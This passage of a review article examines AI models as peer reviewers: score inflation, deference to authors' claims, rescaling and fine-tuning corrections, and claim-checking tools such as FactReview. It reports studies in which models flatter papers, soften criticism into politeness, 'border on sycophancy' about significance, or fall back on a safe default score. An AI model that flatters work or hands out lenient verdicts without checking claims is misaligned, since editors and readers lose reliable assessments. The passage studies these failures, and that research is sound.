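Musgrave had Claude Opus 5.5 review the working paper, and several of his objections came from that review, which he considered fast and pointed. This supports the narrower claim that an AI review can be useful to an author.

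Erz (2026), in *Gary King is Wrong About Peer-Review*, collects further criticisms from other researchers, including that few of the papers were qualitative, that a language model had generated the criteria for comparing the reviews, and that the editors may not have been experts on the papers' topics. The last criticism would matter most, because an editor outside the field could easily prefer a confident, well-organised review whose demands a specialist would dismiss.

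Turner points out that King and Worthington do not claim to have tested peer review's other job, helping editors decide what to publish. Score inflation does its harm by affecting those decisions.

### Two medical comparisons that disagree

King and Worthington cite two 2026 comparisons with opposite results. In one, by Rajakumar, Sankaran and Ashok, human reviewers of 119 articles in *BMJ Open* raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT did. Rajakumar and colleagues conclude that AI can screen papers for basic errors but lacks "insight, critical judgment, and contextual awareness".

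In the cardiology study *AI as a peer reviewer*, Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini wrote the AI reviews. Two investigators first rewrote all 118 reviews in a common format to hide which ones came from a model. Two editors then scored each review from 0 to 2 in seven areas, such as focus, balance and precision. The AI reviews averaged 13.2 points out of 14 and the human ones 11.4. The abstract reports a significant advantage for the AI reviews in five areas, but the advantage was significant in six according to the study's own figures.

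Both results could be right. A clear review that covers the standard topics would get high marks from an editor but could still contribute few points of its own. In the study by Kim and colleagues, the models tended to repeat one another, which fits this explanation. Differences in the models and prompts used may matter just as much.

The cardiology study is more relevant to leniency than the others because it also compared recommendations with the journal's decisions. The AI reviews recommended rejection for 12 of the 20 rejected manuscripts. Human reviewers had a majority view on 16 of those manuscripts, and the majority recommended rejection for 9. For accepted manuscripts, the AI reviews favoured publication in 15 of 20 cases and the human majority in 14 of 16. In this small sample, the AI reviews were no more lenient than the human ones.

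However, the models may have been able to look up the editorial decisions. They ran in "deep research" mode, which normally includes web searches, and all 40 papers have since been published, the rejected ones presumably elsewhere. If a paper was already online, a model could have found out which journal had accepted it.

An early result from the *BMJ* also favours the models. In *Quality and Comprehensiveness of Peer Reviews of Journal Submissions*, Alahdab, Franco and colleagues had an editor rate 25 AI reviews and 10 human reviews of five submissions on a standard questionnaire scored from 1 to 5. The AI reviews averaged 4.1 for identifying strengths and weaknesses, compared with 2.7 for the human reviews, and 3.7 compared with 1.8 for comments on the writing, tables and figures. Ratings of five submissions by one editor are weak evidence, and the full study will cover 200 submissions.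 The models included GPT-4o, whose scores for ICLR papers hardly varied with the papers' quality.

### An AI review for every paper at AAAI-26

The largest deployment so far was at the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Each of the 22,977 papers sent for full review received at least two human reviews and one clearly labelled AI review. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) describes the system, which used GPT-5 in several stages and produced all the AI reviews in less than a day.

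The organisers surveyed authors, reviewers and chairs. Respondents found the AI reviews useful, and preferred them to the human ones for technical accuracy and suggestions for improvement. About half of the reviewers and chairs who answered thought the AI reviews had found issues that people would have missed. About one in seven said an AI review had changed their evaluation of a paper, and more than half said it had not. Respondents also thought the AI reviews overemphasised minor issues, as did the scientists in the study by Kim and colleagues.

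These are opinions about the reviews, and a reviewer who thinks an AI comment is technically accurate may not have checked it. Neither Verma nor King and Worthington mentions scores in the AI reviews or describes any survey results about scores, so the survey is not evidence for or against score inflation.

Verma's own experiment included the same model. Six OpenAI models reviewed 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o1 and o3-mini accepted nearly all of them, and o3 and GPT-5 accepted about two thirds. The conference had accepted less than 25% of all its submissions. If accepted papers made up a larger share of the 137, GPT-5 was less lenient than this comparison suggests.

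### Why good comments can come with inflated scores

Writing a good criticism and choosing a good score are different tasks. Almost every paper has five real weaknesses, so naming them doesn't show that one paper is worse than another. To score a paper, a reviewer also has to judge how much each weakness matters and how the paper compares with others in the field. The most common complaints in the study by Kim and colleagues were about this kind of judgment. A model that treats a routine omission as a serious flaw has a poor basis for a score, even if everything in its review is true.

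This also explains how a reviewer can be too strict and too lenient at once. In the ICLR comparison, GPT-5 raised far more concerns than human reviewers did but gave much higher scores. If a model finds dozens of problems in good and bad papers alike, it can't reject every paper with a long list, and it may end up giving nearly all of them a similar score.

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* (2026), the computer scientist James Zou, who helped organise Agents4Science, says that AI is best at checkable inconsistencies and technical issues. He considers it weaker at judging the novelty or significance of research, where its assessments can "border on sycophancy". King told Times Higher Education almost the opposite, that AI "takes away that sycophancy", by which he meant the efforts of authors, reviewers and editors not to offend one another. They could both be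 right. A model may point out a missing control more bluntly than a colleague would, and then call the paper an important contribution anyway. (The high significance ratings from Kim and colleagues don't contradict Zou, because they measure how much a criticism matters, not how well the models judge the importance of the research.)

Ratings of comments also don't account for what the reviewer missed. Suppose a paper has four small gaps and one serious flaw: it trained and tested its model on the same data, which makes its main result worthless. A reviewer that accurately describes the four gaps, with quotations, but never mentions the data would get full marks for correctness and evidence, even though it deferred to the paper's most important false claim.

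### Which results bear on deference

The comments about strengths in the study by Kim and colleagues come closest to direct evidence that AI reviewers check claims. In 28 of them, the scientists praised a model for reading the authors' code, and in 15 for noticing inconsistencies within a paper. For example, GPT-5.2 compared an equation in a physics paper with the paper's algorithm and code, and found that readers couldn't tell which version the authors had used. No other reviewer, human or AI, checked this. The expert was impressed and admitted to not making such checks regularly because they take too long.

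Current models can check a paper's claims against its own materials, at least when they have the files and a prompt that requires evidence. The study doesn't show how often they catch false claims, because nobody knew how many the papers contained. All 82 papers later appeared in Nature journals, so badly flawed ones were probably rare.

GeekWeek Interia's *AI sprawdziła badania medyczne. Ludzie przestali być potrzebni?*, a Polish news report, describes a newer preprint that tested 15 models on papers with known errors. A team led by Ruslan Rust at the University of Southern California gave the models the three papers with inserted errors from the 2008 *BMJ* experiment. Claude Opus 5.5 found 96% of the errors, GPT-6.1 Sol found 94%, and the weakest model found more than half, compared with 27% for the human reviewers. The models could have learned about this well-known experiment in training,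 but the best detection rate was even higher, at 99%, in a further test on 58 clinical trials published in 2026.

This is strong evidence that the best models of late 2026 need not defer to a paper's account of its methods. It is weaker evidence of how they handle contradictory numbers or overstated conclusions, because the errors were methodological, the kind that clinical trial guidelines cover, and a model that knows the guidelines can go through them one by one. The computer scientist Nihar Shah told *Science* that the comparison is a little unfair because a language model won't stop looking for errors. Nobody had asked the human reviewers to list every error.

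## Attempts to correct the scores and to make reviewers check claims

Language models may review papers leniently because they learned in training to give agreeable answers, lack information about how few papers a venue accepts, default to a safe score when uncertain, or read papers without checking them. Each explanation suggests a different correction, so we can partly test an explanation by seeing whether its correction works.

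### Agreeable training and unknown acceptance rates

Companies train chat models partly on people's ratings, which tend to favor pleasing answers, so these models might tend to praise papers. Fichtl and colleagues found that Llama 4 Scout often ended its reviews by recommending publication, although the prompt hadn't asked for a recommendation. In *CLAIMCHECK*, Ou, Walden and colleagues (2025) asked four models to make human reviewers' criticisms more specific, but the models tended to make them more polite instead.

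However, most chat models go through some training of this kind, and their scores still differ widely. In the 12-model comparison by Li and colleagues, Llama-3.3-70B scored ICLR papers well above the human average and GPT-5.4 somewhat below it. GPT-4o was lenient when it scored papers and strict when it acted as area chair, although its training was the same in both roles. Testing the explanation properly would require giving the same papers and prompt to one model before and after this stage of training. None of these results comes from such a test, so the explanation remains a conjecture.

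The acceptance-rate explanation is easier to test, because the prompt can state the rate. Guo tried this, and it did not close the gap between the lenient and strict versions of Claude Opus. Bonifazi and colleagues included the rate in their strict prompt, which may have helped to lower the scores, but the models were still poor at separating accepted papers from rejected ones. Not knowing the rate may therefore explain some of the inflation, but it can't explain the poor ranking, because a model that knows the rate and sees one paper at a time still has to work out whether to reject that paper.

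### A safe score that is not in the middle

In *Evaluating the Impact of Reviewer Guideline Design on LLM-Based Automated Peer Review*, Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026) had three open-weight models score 1,500 ICLR 2024 submissions from 1 to 10. Given only the paper and a request for a rating, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a large share of the papers the same score, which the researchers describe as the dataset's mean and a safe default guess. A reviewer that can't tell how good a paper is can limit its error by giving every paper a middling score.

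There is good evidence that some models retreat to one score, but the researchers' own error figures suggest that this score is generous. They measured the root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between the model's score and the human average. Human averages at ICLR have a standard deviation of about 1.3, so a model that always gave the overall human mean would have an RMSE of about 1.3. Qwen3-30B-A3B's was 3.06. A nearly constant score with that RMSE must lie about √(3.06² − 1.3²) = 2.8 points from the human mean. That mean was about 5, so the usual score was probably 8. In Alharbi's audit, too, the text-only scores averaged about 7 for weak and strong papers alike.

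### Official and generated guidelines

Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada mainly wanted to find out which reviewing guidelines bring a model's scores closest to human ones. They tried the official guidelines of ICLR, NeurIPS and ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles reviewing for computational linguistics conferences. They also had ChatGPT rewrite these as short instructions, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro generate new guidelines from 90 human reviews. They had classed 30 of these reviews as good, 30 as middling and 30 as bad, based on features such as length and consistency.

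| RMSE against human scores | Qwen3-30B-A3B | DeepSeek-R1-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No guidelines | 3.06 | 3.86 | 3.58 |
| NeurIPS, official | 2.07 | 2.72 | 2.51 |
| ICLR, official | 2.91 | 2.91 | 2.89 |
| ARR, official | 3.18 | 3.27 | 3.32 |
| NeurIPS, rewritten | 3.08 | 3.18 | 3.32 |
| ICLR, rewritten | 2.99 | 3.05 | 3.09 |
| ARR, rewritten | 2.97 | 3.06 | 3.16 |
| Generated from good reviews | 3.22 | 3.13 | 3.48 |
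| Generated from bad reviews | 3.14 | 3.06 | 3.69 |
| From good reviews, adding up points | 4.42 | 4.26 | 4.57 |
| From bad reviews, adding up points | 4.28 | 4.26 | 4.62 |

They conclude that guidelines reduce the error and that official ones work better than generated ones. This holds for the official NeurIPS and ICLR guidelines, but two of the 18 results with official or rewritten guidelines were slightly worse than with no guidelines, and the official ARR guidelines did worse than some of the generated ones. It made little difference whether Gemini had learned from good reviews or bad ones.

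The official NeurIPS text did best by a wide margin, even though the papers came from ICLR, and rewriting it removed most or all of that advantage. One possible reason is that the official text evidently includes the NeurIPS checklist, which covers items such as error bars and a limitations section, while the rewritten version leaves the checklist out. In the only example the study prints in full, Qwen3-30B-A3B gave a paper a 6 with the official text and criticized it for missing code, error bars, hyperparameters and limitations, citing checklist questions by number. With the guidelines from bad reviews, it gave the same paper an 8.

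These complaints are a dubious reason for a lower score. ICLR authors had not written their papers for the NeurIPS checklist, and the researchers had removed the appendices, where authors often put hyperparameters. If the model found such gaps in nearly every paper, its scores would have moved closer to the human ones even if it judged the research no better than before.

The lowest error in the table, 2.07, is higher than the 1.3 that would result from giving every paper the mean human score. In the study's plots, scores spread out more under the official guidelines and follow human scores more closely. But the study reports no correlations, so we can't tell how much the ranking improved.

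### Why adding up points made the scores worse

In the last two rows of the table, the model had to calculate its score from a generated checklist of ten strengths and ten faults. Each strength it found added a point and each fault subtracted one, giving a total between −10 and 10. A formula then converted the total to the usual scale:

score = 1 + 9 × (total + 10) / 20, rounded to a whole number

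Adding the arithmetic to the guidelines raised the error by about a point. Li, Ishibashi and Oyamada suggest that models do better when they can weigh a paper as a whole.

The formula itself is a likely cause. Each answer is worth only 0.45 points, so strengths can easily outweigh a fatal flaw. A paper with all ten strengths and one fault totals 9, which converts to 9.55 and rounds to 10, even if the fault is that its claims go beyond its evidence. Deference to stated results makes this worse, because authors usually claim most of the strengths on such a list, and a model that accepts these claims will award the points.

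Some of the questions were also badly worded. The list of faults from good reviews includes "Do the results actually support the main claims made in the paper?", so a paper whose results do support its claims loses a point. But the checklist from bad reviews has no reversed questions and did about as badly, so the wording can't be the main problem.

### Rescaling the scores afterwards

If a model's scores are merely too high or too close together, we can leave the model alone and correct the scores. The usual method is to take papers with known human scores and fit a line that predicts the human score from the model's:

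rescaled score = h̄ + b × (mᵢ − m̄), where b = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²

In the invented example from the first section, b is 1.0 / 0.08 = 12.5 for Model B and 0.2 / 0.08 = 2.5 for Model C.

| | Human | Model B | B rescaled | Model C | C rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper 1 | 3 | 6.8 | 3.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |
| Paper 2 | 5 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 6.8 | 5.0 |
| Paper 3 | 6 | 7.0 | 5.5 | 7.2 | 6.0 |
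| Paper 4 | 8 | 7.2 | 8.0 | 7.0 | 5.5 |

Rescaling turns Model B's scores into almost exactly the human ones but, as expected, does little for Model C's.

Model B's result is fragile, though, because rescaling multiplies noise as well as real differences. If its score for a paper varies by 0.2 from one run to the next, the rescaled score varies by 2.5 points, enough to turn a clear reject into a borderline paper. Averaging 25 independent runs would reduce the variation to 0.5 points. If the scores used to fit the line were just as noisy, b would shrink to about 4.2, and the worst and best papers would get about 4.7 and 6.3 on average instead of 3 and 8.

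The correction also applies only to the model and prompt used to fit it. Li and colleagues warn that companies change their commercial models, so results may shift even with the randomness setting at zero. If an update raised Model B's average by 0.2, every rescaled score would rise by 2.5 points. Calibrating the prompt instead also has limits. At Agents4Science, tuning the prompt for correlation still left the models' averages almost two points apart.

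The GPT-4o reviews that Sharma and colleagues generated show this kind of compression. The overall ratings and the sub-scores for soundness, presentation and contribution hardly rose with paper quality, and the model's stated confidence was almost always 4. The sub-scores and confidence would therefore add little information for correcting the overall ratings.

Rescaling can work when a model's scores distinguish between papers. *Style over Substance?* (2026) converted the scores that Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash gave 504 ICLR 2026 papers into probabilities of acceptance, fitting the conversion on some papers and testing it on the rest. The converted scores of all three models predicted acceptance better than assigning every paper the same probability, and Claude's did best. Claude's original scores ranked an accepted paper above a rejected one 71% of the time, and rescaling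 cannot raise that figure because it keeps the papers in the same order.

### Training on human reviews

A more thorough correction is to fine-tune the model, which means training it further on human reviews so that it learns what scores people give. Fang and colleagues trained several small reviewers on about 4,000 ICLR 2025 papers and tested them on 1,000 from 2026. They measured how closely the scores matched human ones with

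score alignment = 1 − |model's score − human average| / range of the scale

The table sets this beside the share of inserted reasoning flaws that each reviewer found in the partial repeat of Dycke and Gurevych's experiment.

| Reviewer | Model | Score alignment | Flaws found |
|---|---|---|---|
| CycleReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.84 | 2% |
| DeepReview | Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.85 | 5% |
| ReviewRL | Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.89 | 17% |
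| ProReviewer | Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.88 | 27% |
| AgentReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.78 | 15% |
| TreeReview | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.80 | 19% |
| AI Scientist-v2 | Qwen3.5-397B, prompted | 0.83 | 21% |

Training brings the scores closer to human ones. Without it, the same small model had an alignment of only 0.63 to 0.68 in the three prompted systems.

But a reviewer can reach high alignment without distinguishing stronger papers from weaker ones. On a typical ICLR sample, a reviewer who gave every paper the overall human mean would be off by about one point on average, for an alignment of about 0.9, which is at least as good as anything in the table. In *Style over Substance?*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 reached 0.882 on a similar measure and individual human reviewers reached 0.835, so the constant reviewer would score higher than both. Training also rewarded ReviewRL and ProReviewer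 for alignment, which could teach a model to default to a safe score, this time one that really is in the middle.

Little evidence suggests that matching human scores improves checking. CycleReviewer and DeepReview matched human scores better than the prompted systems did but found far fewer flaws, although the prompted systems used a model about fifty times larger. ReviewRL and ProReviewer are a fairer comparison because they use the same small model, training stages and rewards. They match human scores almost equally well, but ProReviewer found considerably more flaws. Fang and colleagues attribute ProReviewer's better reviews to its log of claims and open questions, which it uses to decide what to read next.

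The log also lets people check ProReviewer's work. Two human reviewers examined 120 of its review points, each of which had to cite log entries. The cited entries supported 98.3% of the points, but only 87.2% of the entries were faithful to the paper. A common mistake was taking a number from the wrong row or column of a table, usually one with merged or multi-level headers.

### Checking one claim at a time

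Of the four explanations, the one with the strongest evidence is that reviewers read without checking, since an instruction to cross-check nearly doubled the detection rate in Alharbi's audit. Claim-checking systems turn that instruction into a procedure of extracting a claim from the paper, finding the evidence for it, and judging whether the evidence supports it.

*RIGOURATE* (James, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) applied these steps to 10,641 claims from the abstracts and introductions of 872 ICLR and NeurIPS papers. Extracting the claims was easier than the other steps. Eight language models voted on which sentences were the authors' own claims, and in a manual check of 200 sentences, they were right more than 98% of the time.

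The best search model, after fine-tuning, usually ranked a relevant passage near the top, but its first 20 results contained on average only 48% of the relevant material. Some claims probably have more than 20 relevant passages, so a score of 100% may not be possible. Still, if the search misses the passage that contradicts a claim, the judging step can't take it into account.

For the last step, a model gave each claim an overstatement score from 0 to 1. Fine-tuning raised a small Qwen model's agreement with the reference scores from 0.32 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, and the best model without fine-tuning reached 0.49. But the reference scores are averages of scores given by language models, and if those models tend to defer to authors, a model trained to imitate them will too. Two people checked 30 of the claims and agreed with the automated scores fairly well (0.62). Showing the annotating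 models a human review of each paper raised their overstatement scores by only 0.028 on average.

James and colleagues also reworded a claim from one paper while leaving the evidence unchanged. The version that said "formally prove" scored 0.85, and a cautious version scored 0.1. This is useful for offsetting LLM reviewers that reward bold claims. However, a model that reacted only to strong words would also pass this test, so a better test would keep the wording and change the evidence.

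Ou and colleagues collected 60 human reviews of 41 rejected NeurIPS papers and linked the criticisms to 154 specific claims. They then gave GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, o3-mini and o1 one disputed claim at a time, with the paper and related work, and asked for a weakness. Between 80% and 86% of the answers raised a different problem from the human reviewer's, and fewer than 10% raised the same one. The answers were often generic, and according to some, the paper did not discuss the claim.

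A model's criticism can differ from the human reviewer's and still be good. GPT-4o made the comparisons, and nobody measured how often a second human reviewer would have raised the same problem. But these older models, which rarely found the human reviewer's problem themselves, did much better when they could see the criticism and only had to classify it. For criticisms of novelty, o1's agreement with the human label was 0.95 when it saw the criticism and 0.13 when it didn't (0 is chance).

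Ballakuraya, Mahyari and Srinivasan (2026), in *Do Methods Support the Claims?*, tested a narrower check. GPT-4o extracted the novelty claims from a paper's introduction, looked for support in the methods section, and wrote a review based on the findings. Four researchers compared its reviews of 20 ICLR 2025 papers with the human reviews. On a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 means that the review captured about half of the human reviewers' concerns, the average was 3.29, but the more experienced evaluators averaged 3.75 and the less experienced ones 2.83.

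The evaluators also saw decoy reviews, written for other papers, but the study doesn't report how they rated the decoys. An automatic similarity measure distinguished the real reviews from the decoys every time, but it could probably have done so from the papers' topics alone. More importantly, the ratings measure overlap with human concerns, so they don't show whether the model's verdicts on the claims were correct.

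### Reviewers that run the code

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) measured those verdicts directly. Its system, built on GPT-5.5, extracts a paper's claims and checks them against the literature, the derivations, the experimental design and the authors' code, which it runs when a claim requires it. It labels each claim as supported, flawed, questioned or unverified, and leaves the decision on the paper to people.

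The test covered 300 papers with human-labelled claims. The first column below shows how often a system accepted a claim labelled flawed or questioned, which is close to a direct measure of deference.

| System | Problem claims accepted | Sound claims accepted | Problem claims caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, single call | 29.6% | 76.8% | 43.7% |
| Claude Code (Claude Opus 5) | 16.8% | 80.4% | 68.9% |
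| Codex (GPT-5.5) | 15.3% | 81.7% | 70.6% |
| FactReview (GPT-5.5) | 6.8% | 77.6% | 76.4% |

Claude Code and Codex are general-purpose coding agents that received the same checking instructions as FactReview. Using the same model, Codex accepted about half as many problem claims as the single call did, and FactReview fewer than a quarter as many. FactReview was not simply harsher, because it accepted about as many sound claims as the single call. (The comparison may favour it a little, since its own software proposed the claims that the annotators then corrected and labelled.)

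Part of FactReview's gain came from having a program assign the final label. GPT-5.5 judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient, and the program then applies fixed rules. When Yue and colleagues gave the model the same evidence, judgments and rules and let it choose the label, the share of problem claims accepted rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. The model can therefore be lenient when choosing the label, even after the evidence has been checked.

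Fixed rules helped here but hurt in the guideline study, probably because the two sets of rules treat contradictions differently. Under FactReview's rules, an unresolved contradiction blocks the "supported" label no matter how much other evidence there is. The additive checklist let other strengths make up for a contradiction.

Running the code contributed less. Yue and colleagues tried it on 28 papers with public code. Missing data or other resources affected 11 papers, software set-up problems affected 9, and crashes affected 7. After repairs, at least one experiment ran to completion for 14 papers, but only 8 papers had runs that gave valid evidence about a claim, which required the same data, metric and model as in the paper. On these 28 papers, turning off code execution raised the share of problem claims accepted only slightly, from 6.5% to 8.0%.

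When running a paper's code works, it can reveal problems that reading would miss. One paper described a system that generates 3D city scenes from text instructions. FactReview ran it on the same scene with the instructions "university campus" and "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. FactReview marked the claim of text control as questioned, although the single call to GPT-5.5 had labelled it as supported. Two further runs gave error scores of about 391, compared with the paper's reported 369, and FactReview marked that claim as questioned too.

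FactReview's reports also helped human reviewers. In a study of 36 papers, students with reviewing experience found 5.6 known problems per paper in 96 minutes on their own, and 9.4 in 25 minutes with a report. They still had reason to check the reports, since they accepted only 84.6% of the findings they examined that were not in their own reviews. The model calls cost about $3.20 per paper, or $14.40 in total for papers where an experiment ran to completion.

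### Claims that the paper cannot settle

Some claims need evidence from outside the paper. Ballakuraya and colleagues give the example of a paper that called its method the "first scalable and reliable" way to generate a certain kind of training data. The methods section can show that the method exists, but checking whether it was the first requires other papers. Removing the literature search from FactReview reduced the share of problem claims it caught by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other check. ProReviewer reads only the paper's text, so it can't judge novelty, confirm what a cited paper says or compare a figure with its description.

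*Peerify* (2026) is a benchmark for checking whether a paper supports what its reviewers say about it. Some of the reviewers' statements can't be confirmed or refuted from the manuscript. Ambiguous and partly supported statements were also difficult for current methods.

Many claims remain unverified even with outside sources. Annotators labelled every claim they could identify in 60 of the papers in the FactReview study. Of about 7,300 claims, they labelled 1,900 (26%) as unverified. Authors may not release their code, data or trained models, and repeating the training is often too expensive. FactReview retrains a model only for a paper's central claims, and only within its budget. Otherwise it runs an evaluation or analysis, which can confirm a trained model's score but doesn't necessarily show whether the authors trained the model on the test data.

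Nor can a reviewer see experiments that the authors left out, and rerunning the published ones would probably just confirm their results.
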